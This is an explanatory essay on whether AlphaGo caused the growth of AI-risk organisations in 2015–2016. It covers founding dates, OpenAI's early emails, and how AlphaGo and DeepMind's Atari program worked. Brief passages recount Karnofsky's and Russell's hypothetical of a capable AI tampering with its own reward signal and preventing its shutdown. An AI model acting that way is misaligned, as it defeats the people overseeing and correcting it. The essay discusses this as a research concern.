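# Did AlphaGo cause the growth of AI risk institutions in 2015 and 2016?

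## What was founded in 2015 and 2016, and how could one tell whether AlphaGo caused it?

AlphaGo is a computer program built by the London company DeepMind to play the board game Go. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the great players of the previous decade, by four games to one. From 2014 to early 2017, organisations concerned about where artificial intelligence (AI) might lead gained money, staff and premises. OpenAI started as a non-profit research laboratory with $1 billion in pledges. Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), a foundation funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, took up AI as a cause. Cambridge and Berkeley gained research centres, the White House released two reports on AI, and a conference in California produced a list of AI principles. The dates of these events provide much of the evidence on whether AlphaGo caused any of them.

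Concern about AI risk is much older than AlphaGo. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to stay under control. A small field grew around this concern. What is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was founded in 2000 and the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published the book *Superintelligence* in 2014. People in the field use "existential risk" to mean a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and "AI safety" to mean research on keeping AI systems, especially more capable future ones, from causing serious harm.

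A machine might do such harm without anyone intending it. Karnofsky gave an example in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written while he was executive director of Open Philanthropy. DeepMind had already built a program that learned to play Atari video games by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error in pursuit of a numerical reward, in this case the score. A far more capable successor working outside a video game might find that the surest way to a high reward is to tamper with whatever measures the reward, and then to stop people from switching the program off. That would technically solve the problem its designers set. The problem of value alignment is how to make a system pursue what people want rather than a faulty specification of it.

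Go matters here because it had long been difficult for computers. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board, trying to capture each other's stones or surround territory. The rules are simple, but there are more possible positions than atoms in the universe, as DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis (2016), pointed out in *AlphaGo*. Before AlphaGo, programs had played only as well as amateurs. AlphaGo combined a search through possible moves with deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data.

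### Three dates for one program

AlphaGo's first big win was against Fan Hui, the reigning European champion. It beat him 5–0 behind closed doors in London from 5 to 9 October 2015, according to Google Research's *AlphaGo*. Manning recalled in *AlphaGo v Fan Hui match* that he got a phone call asking whether he was free that week, but wasn't told why. He had to sign a non-disclosure agreement before DeepMind explained that it wanted him as referee.

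The public learned of the result on 27 January 2016, when *Nature* published a paper describing the program, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016). The match against Lee Sedol took place in Seoul from 9 to 15 March. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) reports that the program won the last game after 280 moves.

AlphaGo might have been what political scientists call a focusing event, which is a sudden, visible event that moves an issue up the public or political agenda, as a reactor accident does for nuclear safety. But for almost sixteen weeks after it beat Fan Hui, AlphaGo could have influenced only the few people who knew about it.

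### When does an institution begin?

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence opened in Cambridge in October 2016, seven months after the Seoul match. But Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk had announced the £10 million grant for it on 3 December 2015, while AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui was still secret (*Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, 2015). The proposal must be older still, because it answered a call from the Leverhulme Trust. *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015) described a ten-year centre with branches at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley, which would be hard to plan, submit and get approved in the eight weeks between Fan Hui's defeat and the announcement.

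OpenAI was announced on 11 December 2015, also while AlphaGo's result was still secret, but private emails date the decision to start it much earlier. The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* show Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, asking Elon Musk on 25 May 2015 about starting "a Manhattan Project for AI". On 24 June Altman sent a plan for a first group of seven to ten people, and Musk replied "Agree on all". *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, Field's list of court exhibits, shows that by October the two were discussing a commitment of $100 million.

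Open Philanthropy named AI risk a priority cause in March 2015, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). Around May, it promised at least $1 million to a grants competition that the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run non-profit, was holding with Musk's money. On 6 May 2016, about seven weeks after the Seoul match, Karnofsky announced in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that AI would be a "major priority" for Open Philanthropy that year.

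Open Philanthropy had talked several times with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and textbook author, about supporting his work. It wrote that it began to discuss a new centre with him in concrete terms only after making AI a major priority. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *UC Berkeley* (2016), a short notice of the resulting grant, appeared on 29 August 2016.

The table lists these with the other initiatives of the period, in the order they were decided on. Where the day of a decision is unknown, "by" marks the latest possible date, and the decision may have been made much earlier.

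| Institution or step | Decision or funding | Opening or announcement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge | By July 2013 | July 2013 | Timelines Wiki |
| AI ethics board at Google, set up with its purchase of DeepMind | By January 2014 | 26 January 2014 | Timelines Wiki |
| Future of Life Institute | By spring 2014 | March–May 2014 | Timelines Wiki |
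| One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, Stanford | By autumn 2014 | Autumn 2014 | Timelines Wiki |
| Future of Life Institute's research grants | January 2015 (Musk's $10 million) | 1 July 2015 | GiveWell; Timelines Wiki |
| Open Philanthropy adopts AI risk as a cause | March 2015 | August 2015 (grant of $1,186,000) | GiveWell |
| OpenAI | 24 June 2015 | 11 December 2015 | Field; Timelines Wiki |
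| Strategic AI Research Centre, Oxford and Cambridge | By July 2015 (from the institute's grants) | Around 2015 | CSER; Timelines Wiki |
| **AlphaGo beats Fan Hui** | | **5–9 October 2015, in secret** | Google Research |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | By 3 December 2015 | October 2016 | CSER |
| ***Nature* paper on AlphaGo** | | **27 January 2016** | Hassabis |
| **AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol** | | **9–15 March 2016** | Hassabis |
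| Open Philanthropy makes AI a major priority | By May 2016 | 6 May 2016 | Karnofsky |
| White House reports on AI | By June 2016 (first workshops) | 12 October 2016 | Timelines Wiki |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | August 2016 ($5,555,550) | 29 August 2016 | Open Philanthropy |
| Partnership on AI, an industry body | By September 2016 | 28 September 2016 | Timelines Wiki |
| Asilomar conference and AI principles | By January 2017 | 5–8 January 2017 | Timelines Wiki |
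| Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI | By March 2017 | March 2017 | Timelines Wiki |

### Five tests

Five questions help in judging whether AlphaGo caused any given row.

1. Timing: did the decision come after the event?
2. Records: do the founders' own documents from the time name AlphaGo as a reason?
3. Private knowledge: if the decision came before 27 January 2016, could the people making it have known anyway?
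4. Acceleration: did growth speed up after the event, compared with how fast it was already going?
5. Fit: did the institution go on to do the sort of work that this trigger would suggest?

Timing is the only one of the five that can settle a case outright, and it can only rule AlphaGo out, because a decision made before the Fan Hui match cannot be a result of it. A later decision might be, but timing alone can't show that it was, since everything else that happened in 2016 also came after the match.

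The founders' records need more care. OpenAI's launch statement, which Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reprinted, credits deep learning with outstanding results in recognising images, translating and recognising speech. It has nothing about Go. In Cambridge Machine Learning Group's *Zoubin Ghahramani appointed Deputy Director of the new Leverhulme Centre* (2016), from 4 January 2016, Ghahramani's examples of machine progress are images, translation and driving. It would be a mistake to make much of the missing Go program in either case, since hardly anyone outside DeepMind could have mentioned it yet. What these statements do give is positive evidence that their authors had other results in mind. (The OpenAI statement was also a recruiting pitch. Musk told Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent", so it is an imperfect guide to the founders' motives.)

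Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's first research director, was a co-author of the paper by Silver and colleagues. He may well have known how strong AlphaGo was becoming before the public did, and that could have affected his decision to join OpenAI, which he confirmed only on the day it was announced. But such private knowledge is a poor explanation for the founding of the laboratory as a whole. Altman and Musk had agreed their plan more than three months before Fan Hui played AlphaGo, and none of the 2015 emails in the archive mentions Go.

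Acceleration is the hardest to judge, because the field was already speeding up. Karnofsky noted in May 2016 that attendance at NIPS, the main machine-learning conference, seemed to have grown rapidly for a decade, and he counted six heavily funded AI laboratories founded since 2010. If concern about AI grew along with AI, 2016 would have been a bigger year than 2015 even without AlphaGo's match in Seoul. Deep learning may have led to both AlphaGo and the concern, in which case they would have appeared around the same time even if neither caused the other.

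The Berkeley centre's timing is compatible with AlphaGo as a cause, but its research subject predates the match. The first research topic listed on Open Philanthropy's grant page is value alignment through inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine works out what people want by observing what they do. Russell already had a grant to work on that problem from the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition, and the 2016 grant added a centre and five years of funding.

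### Counting the decisions

The table has fifteen entries besides AlphaGo's own three. Nine of the fifteen decisions came before 27 January 2016, when the public could first have heard of AlphaGo. Eight of those nine also came before the Fan Hui match, so private knowledge of its result can't explain them. The ninth, to fund the Leverhulme Centre, came after the match, but the result could have influenced the funders only if it had leaked from DeepMind and they had then decided very quickly.

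The exact proportion is weak evidence because it depends on which decisions one lists. Counting only those made in 2015 and 2016 gives five before publication and four after, a much less lopsided split. Counting decisions also gives a workshop series the same weight as a billion-dollar laboratory.

The six later entries are more informative than the ratio. Four of them were further steps by people who were already committed. Open Philanthropy raised the priority of a cause it had adopted a year earlier, then funded Russell's centre, then gave money to OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute held the Asilomar conference as a successor to its January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico. Only the Partnership on AI and the White House reports have no forerunner in the table, so on dates alone they are the most likely to have been caused by AlphaGo.

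### What the dates leave open

A later event can still make an institution grow faster or larger after someone has decided to found it, and AlphaGo may have done this for OpenAI in February 2016. On 19 February, about three weeks after the *Nature* paper, Musk wrote to his co-founders that DeepMind's chance of success was rising every year and that they needed "a high sense of urgency". Three days later he told Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, to offer higher salaries. He wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and was "obviously making major progress". He doesn't name AlphaGo, but it is hard to think what else DeepMind had shown publicly that month.

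But the bidding had begun earlier. On 11 December 2015 Altman wanted to add $100,000 to $200,000 to everyone's yearly pay because he had heard that DeepMind was preparing counteroffers, and the day after the launch the founding team got a rise of $100,000 each. So AlphaGo could at most have intensified a rivalry that was already raising pay. The timing test cannot measure that, because its result for OpenAI is the same whether the February effect was large or nil.

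The other difficulty is that much of the testimony about OpenAI's origins relies on memory and comes from a lawsuit in which Musk accused Altman and others of betraying its founding mission. At the trial in 2026, Musk traced OpenAI to a conversation with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "specieist" for putting human survival above that of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reported Altman's testimony that he almost didn't start OpenAI because Google seemed so far ahead. Both men were describing events from eleven years earlier, and both had strong reasons to want to be believed. The judge remarked that the case came down to "who the jurors are going to believe", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026). KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury sided with Altman and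 the judge dismissed Musk's claims, but the verdict did not establish what motivated the founders in 2015.

When a recollection and an email from the time disagree, the email deserves more trust. But documents from the time can also be slanted, and those written for publication are more slanted than private letters. Open Philanthropy was unusually frank about its reasons for giving, but it still let staff at the Future of Life Institute and at Berkeley review what it wrote about their grants before publishing it.

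## How did AlphaGo work, and how far did it beat expectations?

AlphaGo was more likely to change people's minds about AI if it surprised them, but experts disagreed at the time about how surprising it was. Much of the disagreement was over whether the program's strength came from new ideas or from a large number of computers, which is hard to judge without knowing how it worked.

### Why brute force failed

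In principle, a computer could play Go perfectly by examining every possible sequence of moves. Silver and colleagues estimate that a game has roughly bᵈ possible sequences, where b is the number of legal moves in a typical position and d is the length of the game. Chess has about 35 legal moves per position and a game lasts about 80 moves, which gives around 10¹²³ sequences. Go has about 250 legal moves per position and a game lasts about 150 moves, which gives around 10³⁶⁰.

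Chess is also too big to search completely, but chess programs can look a limited number of moves ahead and score the resulting positions with a formula. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used a formula that people designed by hand. Nobody managed to write a good enough formula for Go, where the value of a stone can depend on stones all over the board.

From 2006 the best Go programs used a method called Monte Carlo tree search. To judge a position, the program plays the game out to the end many times with quick, partly random moves and counts how often each side wins. It spends more of these playouts on the moves that are doing well. In 2008 a program called MoGo used this method to beat a professional, with a handicap in its favour, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis on the long game of AI* (2026). David Silver,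 one of MoGo's creators, later led the work on AlphaGo. But in the summer of 2014, *Go-bot, go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) still suggested only that randomness might finally let computers master the game.

### Learning from people, then from itself

AlphaGo kept the tree search and added neural networks to guide it. DeepMind first trained a "policy network" to guess what a strong human would play. The network processed the board like a small image and gave every legal move a probability. It learned from about 30 million positions in games between strong players on an online server. Training took three weeks on 50 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that usually run neural networks. On positions it hadn't seen before, the most accurate version picked the human's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best result from other research groups.

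DeepMind didn't use that version in matches, because it took more than ten times as long per position as the match version, which was right 55.4% of the time. When AlphaGo used the slower network in its search, it won only 5% of games against AlphaGo with the match version.

Imitating people isn't the same as winning, so DeepMind made a copy of the network and improved it by reinforcement learning. The copy played about 1.3 million games against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Each update changed the network's weights (the adjustable numbers inside it, written ρ) in proportion to

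z × ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂ρ

where p(a|s) is the probability that the network gave to move a in position s, and z is the reward. After a win, this makes the moves that the network played more likely. After a loss, it makes them less likely. After one day of training, the new network beat the original in more than 80% of games. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, without looking ahead at all.

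AlphaGo also had to judge who was winning, so DeepMind trained a "value network", which scores a position from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). When trained on complete human games, the network memorised results instead of learning to judge positions, because successive positions differ by only one stone and share the same result. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then had the improved policy network play another 30 million games against itself, and trained the value network on one position from each. With this data the two errors were almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

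### How the search chose a move

Before each move AlphaGo ran many simulations. Each one started from the current position and worked its way down a tree of possible moves, choosing at every step the move with the highest value of

Q + u, where u = c × P × √T / (1 + N)

Here Q is the average result of earlier simulations that included the move, and P is the move's probability according to the policy network. N is the number of times simulations have tried this move, T is the number of times they have tried any move from this position, and c is a constant. The bonus u leads the search to try plausible moves early. It shrinks as a move is tried more often, so in the long run the search chooses moves mainly by Q.

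When a simulation reached the edge of the tree, AlphaGo evaluated the position there in two ways. The value network gave it a score, v. A much cruder policy, which needed 2 microseconds per move where the policy network needed 3 milliseconds, also played the game out to the end, giving a result z of +1 or −1. AlphaGo mixed the two:

V = (1 − λ) × v + λ × z

It then included V in the running average Q of every move on the path. When its time ran out, it played the move it had tried most often.

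DeepMind set c to 5 and λ to 0.5 for the match against Fan Hui. Suppose that AlphaGo has run 36 simulations from a position with only two possible moves (the other numbers here are invented):

| | Move A | Move B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, P | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Times tried, N | 31 | 5 |
| Average result, Q | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Bonus, u | 5 × 0.8 × 6 / 32 = 0.75 | 5 × 0.2 × 6 / 6 = 1.00 |
| Q + u | 1.05 | 1.10 |

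The next simulation goes to B because the search has hardly explored it, even though A has the better average and the higher probability. Suppose the value network scores the resulting position at +0.4 and the quick playout ends in a loss. Then V = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.3. B's average drops to about 0.03 and its total to about 0.90. A's total is now about 1.06, so the following simulation goes to A.

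The search took its move probabilities from the network that imitated humans, even though the self-trained network was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues found that the full program played better this way. They guessed that this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

### The results

AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs while running on a single machine with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs. It won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone, one of the strongest commercial programs, even when Crazy Stone got four free moves at the start. The version that played Fan Hui ran on many machines, with 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs.

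AlphaGo's 5–0 score against Fan Hui counts only the formal games, which the two sides had agreed in advance would decide the match. They also played five faster, informal games, and Fan Hui won two of them, so AlphaGo's overall record was 8–2.

AlphaGo won four of its five games against Lee Sedol and lost the fourth, and all five ended in resignation, according to *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*. The most famous moment was AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game. The network that imitated humans gave a chance of about 1 in 10,000 that a person would play it, and Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply. Google DeepMind quotes Lee as saying that he thought AlphaGo was merely a machine until he saw that move. It also says over 200 million people watched the match.

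### Was it a decade early?

Silver and colleagues wrote that experts had believed a win over a professional to be at least ten years off, and cited three works. Two were from 2000 and 2002, when a forecast of "at least a decade" would have been correct. The third was a 2014 *Wired* article in which Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, guessed that a machine might win without a handicap in maybe ten years, but added that he didn't like to make predictions. In *Superintelligence*, published the same year, Bostrom noted that Go programs had been improving by about one dan (one rank) a year and at that rate might beat the world champion in about a decade.

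AlphaGo beat Fan Hui about a year and a half after Coulom's guess, and Lee less than two years after Bostrom's book came out. Both forecasts therefore overestimated the wait by about eight years, although Coulom's was an offhand remark and Bostrom's depended on a trend continuing.

Some people had expected it sooner. The day before the Seoul match began, the AI researcher Miles Brundage collected several examples in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016). In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in computer Go and predicted that programs would overtake the best humans in four years, which was off by one year. In 2015, Michael Bowling, who built a program that essentially solved one form of poker, told Brundage that superhuman Go would take five years at most. Brundage knew of no careful survey of experts, and thought the claims that Go would take a decade were arguably cherry-picked. That's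 fair, but his own examples were also hand-picked, after the result was known. Still, they show that forecasts varied a lot. Yamashita and Bostrom both extrapolated from past progress, and their answers were about nine years apart.

Progress in computer Go had also sped up shortly before DeepMind published its result. Facebook's program darkforest had gained two or three dan in a few months, and in January 2016 an experimental version of the program Zen briefly reached 7 dan on the same server. Both used neural networks, so deep learning was already making Go programs stronger outside DeepMind. Facebook had one or two people working on its program, compared with 15 to 20 at DeepMind.

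### More computers or better ideas?

Brundage mainly argued that the gap between AlphaGo on a large cluster and Crazy Stone on one machine overstated the progress in algorithms, because the two differed in hardware as well as method. Silver and colleagues published enough data to check this. They measured strength in Elo points, a scale on which a player with a 230-point lead wins about 79% of games.

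| Program | CPUs | GPUs | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo's search without neural networks | 48 | 0 | 1,457 |
| Crazy Stone | 32 | 0 | 1,929 |
| AlphaGo | 48 | 1 | 2,181 |
| AlphaGo | 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo, as it played Fan Hui | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |
| AlphaGo, largest version | 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 |

(These ratings come from separate tournaments with slightly different time limits, so small gaps don't mean much.)

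The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was 1,211 Elo points stronger than Crazy Stone. With a single GPU, AlphaGo's lead was only 252 points. Brundage was right that most of the gap disappears without the extra hardware, but he understated the remaining lead when he called it "only slightly higher", since 252 points means winning about four games in five.

The hardware wouldn't have been much use without the networks, though. AlphaGo's search without networks was weaker than Crazy Stone, despite running on more CPUs. The policy network without search was rated 1,517, also below Crazy Stone. Brundage wrote that AlphaGo beat all earlier programs even without tree search, but this rating contradicts him. AlphaGo was so strong because it combined the networks with search, and GPUs helped because there were now networks for them to run.

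Adding processors soon brought smaller gains. Going from 1 GPU to 8 added 709 Elo points, while going from 8 to 280, along with many more CPUs, added only 278. Discussing the same scaling results in *performance trends in ai*, srconstantin (2017) concluded that exponential growth in hardware gave at best linear growth in Elo, and that doing better would also require new algorithms.

Brundage also extended the trend in the scaling data to the longer thinking time that AlphaGo would have in Seoul, and forecast a rating of around 3,500, about the same as Lee Sedol's. Since DeepMind was also improving the algorithm, he gave AlphaGo a very good chance of winning. So for someone who had read the *Nature* paper closely, most of the surprise came in January 2016. The match in March would have been a bigger shock to people who hadn't been following computer Go.

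### What it showed about general AI

Silver and colleagues argued that AlphaGo was a different kind of achievement from Deep Blue because it examined thousands of times fewer positions and its networks learned by general-purpose methods that might work on other problems.

AlphaGo was still very specialised. DeepMind gave it the rules of Go and some hand-made features, such as whether a standard capturing sequence called a ladder would succeed. Its value network was trained on games with exactly 7.5 points of compensation for White, who moves second, so DeepMind had to use non-standard handicap rules in its tests to keep that number fixed. Go is also an unusually convenient problem. As Dean (2026) explains in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, a program can plan with rules it knows exactly, and there is one clear reward at the end. She describes AlphaGo as a combination of existing methods at very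 large scale, with a lot of careful engineering.

Later programs relied less on human input, though in 2016 nobody could be sure that this would work. AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned without any human games, which resolved Brundage's question about whether DeepMind's method depended on them. AlphaZero (2018) used the same approach for chess and shogi, and MuZero (2020) extended it to Atari games without being given the rules.

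In *From games to biology and beyond*, written for the match's tenth anniversary, Hassabis (2026) said that the match heralded the modern era of AI. He traced several of DeepMind's later systems to AlphaGo, including AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, AlphaProof, which proves mathematical statements, and AlphaEvolve, which searches for better algorithms. Dean agrees about AlphaProof, but doubts that AlphaFold or AlphaEvolve were based on ideas from AlphaGo. Hassabis also thinks that general AI will need more than AlphaGo had, including an understanding of the physical world. He told Fast Company Middle East that even the 37th move was "not true out-of-the-box creativity", which would mean something like inventing a game as deep and beautiful as Go.

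In a comment printed with Hassabis's essay, Lee Sedol called AlphaGo a "roadmap from the future". He was more measured in a lecture that July. Seoul Shinmun's *‘알파고 대국’ 10주년 맞은 이세돌 “상위 기사들이 AI 활용 잘 해* (2026) reported his view that AI has overwhelming ability within limited domains, and that it has widened the gap between Go players because the best ones make better use of it.

These judgements were made with ten years of hindsight, and Hassabis has an interest in AlphaGo's reputation. Brundage's essay is better evidence of what an informed person could conclude in March 2016. He thought people were somewhat too impressed, but he noted that extra hardware alone had taken AlphaGo from amateur to professional strength. This suggested to him that human ability covers only a small part of the possible range, which bears on AI risk. He wrote that with the computers of 10 or 20 years later, the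 same algorithms might have gone straight from amateur to superhuman.

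## Which deep-learning results had already changed minds before AlphaGo?

Neural networks began to overtake older methods at recognising images in 2012, and in 2013 DeepMind had a program that learned to play Atari games from the picture on the screen. People who worried about AI in 2014 and 2015 cited this progress in deep learning, but mostly in general terms, and some of them had been worried before it happened.

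### Recognising images

ImageNet is a collection of over 14 million hand-labelled images. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), an annual contest that began in 2010 used about 1.2 million of them, in 1,000 categories. Every team trained its program on the same images and took the same test. Each program made five guesses per image, and its "top-5 error" was the share of images for which all five were wrong.

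The winner of the 2010 ImageNet competition used older methods and had an error rate of 28.2%. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, later of OpenAI, won with a deep network called AlexNet, which had an error rate of 16.4%. AlexNet slid small filters across the image, each responding to a local pattern, and later layers combined these into larger patterns. Training adjusted the filters until the network's guesses matched the labels, so nobody had to specify the patterns. Karnofsky put the improvement over the previous year at 9.4 percentage points, when about 3 was typical.

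The winning error in the ImageNet challenge fell to 6.7% in 2014 and 3.6% in 2015. The human error of 5.1% often compared with these results comes from one person, who practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500. A second person, who practised on 100, got 12.0% wrong, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (February 2015) reported the first published result below 5.1%, but warned that it did not show that machines are generally better than people at recognising objects. The task was hard for people partly because they had to remember the 1,000 available categories.

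### Speech and sentences

The standard test for speech recognition was Switchboard, a set of recorded telephone conversations between strangers. Programs were scored by the percentage of words they got wrong. According to Karnofsky's summary, this error rate fell from about 24% to about 16% in 2011, when deep networks replaced an older statistical method, and to about 8% by 2015.

The 24% error rate was not the best that older methods could do, so using it as the baseline makes the break with the past look sharper than it was. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015), which reports the 8.0% result, also gives earlier error rates. The best systems had an error rate of 43% in 1995 and 19.3% in 2000, and IBM's own system reached 15.2% in 2004 without deep learning, although in a different evaluation. At first, deep networks mainly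 made good results easier to get, since several groups could now reach 12–14% with much simpler systems.

In 2015, Saon and colleagues cited a 1997 paper's estimate that human error in transcribing conversational speech was around 4%, and expected machines to match it within a decade. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) reported a machine error rate of 5.5%, which it described as still worse than human performance.

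Researchers also began using deep learning to produce sentences. For translation, one network usually converts a sentence into a list of numbers, and a second network uses those numbers to generate the translation one word at a time. If the first network is given an image instead, the second can generate a caption. In 2015, these systems were mostly worse than people. Karnofsky thought they mattered because they showed that deep learning might apply to many kinds of problems.

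### Learning to play from the score

DeepMind's Atari program was different because it chose actions. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) called it a deep Q-network, or DQN, in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. It took in the last four frames of the game, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels and converted to greyscale. For each possible joystick action, it estimated how many points it would go on to score if it took that action now. It usually took the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally tried a random one.

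At first these estimates were worthless. To improve them, DQN compared its estimate for an action with what happened next. It calculated a target,

y = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward it just received, s′ is the new screen, and max Q(s′, a′) is its own estimate for the best action available there. The number γ, slightly below 1, makes later points count for less. Training then adjusted the network to reduce (y − Q)², the squared gap between the target and the original estimate.

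Suppose DQN estimates that moving left is worth 2.0. It moves left, scores 1 point, and estimates that the best action on the new screen is worth 3.0. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 3.0 = 3.7, so training raises the estimate for moving left. Over millions of frames, updates like this also raise the estimates for earlier actions that led to points.

Earlier attempts to combine reinforcement learning with neural networks had often been unstable, partly because successive game frames are similar. DQN stored its last million experiences and trained on random samples from them. It performed much worse when DeepMind turned this off.

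DeepMind used the same network design and learning method for all seven games in the 2013 paper, and gave DQN no information about how any of them worked. The only setting DeepMind changed was how often DQN processed a frame in Space Invaders. It normally processed every fourth frame, which made the game's blinking lasers invisible, so DeepMind had it process every third.

The table gives average scores. The last column converts them to the scale DeepMind adopted in 2015, where random play scores 0% and a skilled human scores 100%.

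| Game | Random play | Human | DQN | DQN as % of human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 31 | 168 | 560% |
| Pong | −20.4 | −3 | 20 | 232% |
| Enduro | 0 | 368 | 470 | 128% |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 7,456 | 4,092 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 3,690 | 581 | 11% |
| Q*bert | 157 | 18,900 | 1,952 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 28,010 | 1,705 | 6% |

DQN was far better than the human player at some games and very bad at others. Mnih and colleagues explained that its worst games need a long-term strategy.

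A larger study followed in *Nature* in February 2015. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, reported that DQN beat earlier machine-learning methods on 43 of 49 games and reached more than 75% of human level on over half of them. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, DQN learned to tunnel through one end of the wall so that the ball would bounce around and destroy bricks from behind.

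### Why Atari mattered most for arguments about risk

The standard argument about AI risk concerns a system that takes actions to maximize a number that doesn't quite match what people wanted. DQN was a small working example of such a system, unlike an image classifier, which only outputs a label. DQN's tunnel strategy in Breakout showed that it could find ways of scoring that nobody had programmed. It was also a better example of generality than AlphaGo, which started with the rules of Go and some hand-made features.

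Stuart Russell cited DQN in a March 2015 interview with Quanta Magazine, *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, seven months before AlphaGo played Fan Hui. He said, "If your newborn baby did that you would think it was possessed." He then used DQN to discuss reward tampering, or "wire-heading". DQN couldn't tamper with its reward because it could act only inside the game. Russell thought tampering would be a serious problem for a machine that could act in the real world, and that such a machine would be much harder to prove safe.

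Russell didn't think DQN was close to human intelligence. A person who needs to get through a locked door thinks of unlocking it, and then of fetching the key. DQN had no such high-level actions, so it made no progress in games that required many steps of planning. But he thought only two or three such problems might remain to be solved before human-level AI. The planning problem took a while to solve. *Learning to Play* (2026) dates success across 57 Atari games to 2020.

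DeepMind trained a separate copy of DQN for each of the 49 games, so the learning method was general, but no single program could play them all.

### Companies were already spending

In January 2014, about a month after the first Atari paper, Google bought DeepMind. It didn't disclose the price, but *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014) cited reports of $400 million to $500 million. Payne's *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind* (2014) quoted the news site Re/code, whose sources said that the deal was largely a way to acquire talent and that Google's chief executive, Larry Page, had led it. According to Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It*, Facebook had also wanted DeepMind, and the deal reportedly required Google to set up an ethics board.

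Commentators mostly saw Google's purchase of DeepMind as a business story. Kopytoff (2014), writing in *Fortune*, thought Google wanted to predict what people would search for, such as hockey scores or new boots. But the price showed that a large company valued a small research group very highly almost two years before AlphaGo played a professional.

Karnofsky counted six heavily funded AI laboratories: DeepMind, Google Brain, Facebook AI Research (announced in 2013), Baidu's Silicon Valley laboratory, Vicarious (which had reportedly raised $72 million), and OpenAI. All six existed before the public heard of AlphaGo. He also quoted a prominent researcher who guessed that industry had invested more in AI in five years than governments had since the 1950s. His remark about rising attendance at NIPS is weaker evidence because he gave no figures, but that growth also began well before AlphaGo.

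### What people said at the time

These results do much better than AlphaGo on the earlier timing test. AlexNet came before every institution in the table of decisions. The first Atari paper came before nearly all of them, though the Cambridge centre of July 2013 is the clear exception. They could therefore have been causes, but we still need to check whether anyone gave them as a reason.

The best-known statement is the open letter of January 2015, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). It said that progress in AI made research on its benefits and pitfalls timely, and it listed "remarkable successes" in speech recognition, image classification, driverless vehicles, translation, walking robots and question answering. The results above don't obviously explain why four of the six were listed, and the letter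 attributes the successes to shared theory, data and processing power without mentioning deep learning. It described AI as progressing "steadily". Galef's announcement of the letter, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015), was more enthusiastic and referred to "rapid progress".

The letter came with a longer document by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*. Its 95 references include neither the AlexNet paper nor the Atari one. It warns that capable systems trained by reinforcement learning might try to control their own reward signals, but it cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for this. It compares long-term research to home insurance, which is worth buying even if a fire is unlikely, and this argument doesn't depend on a recent breakthrough.

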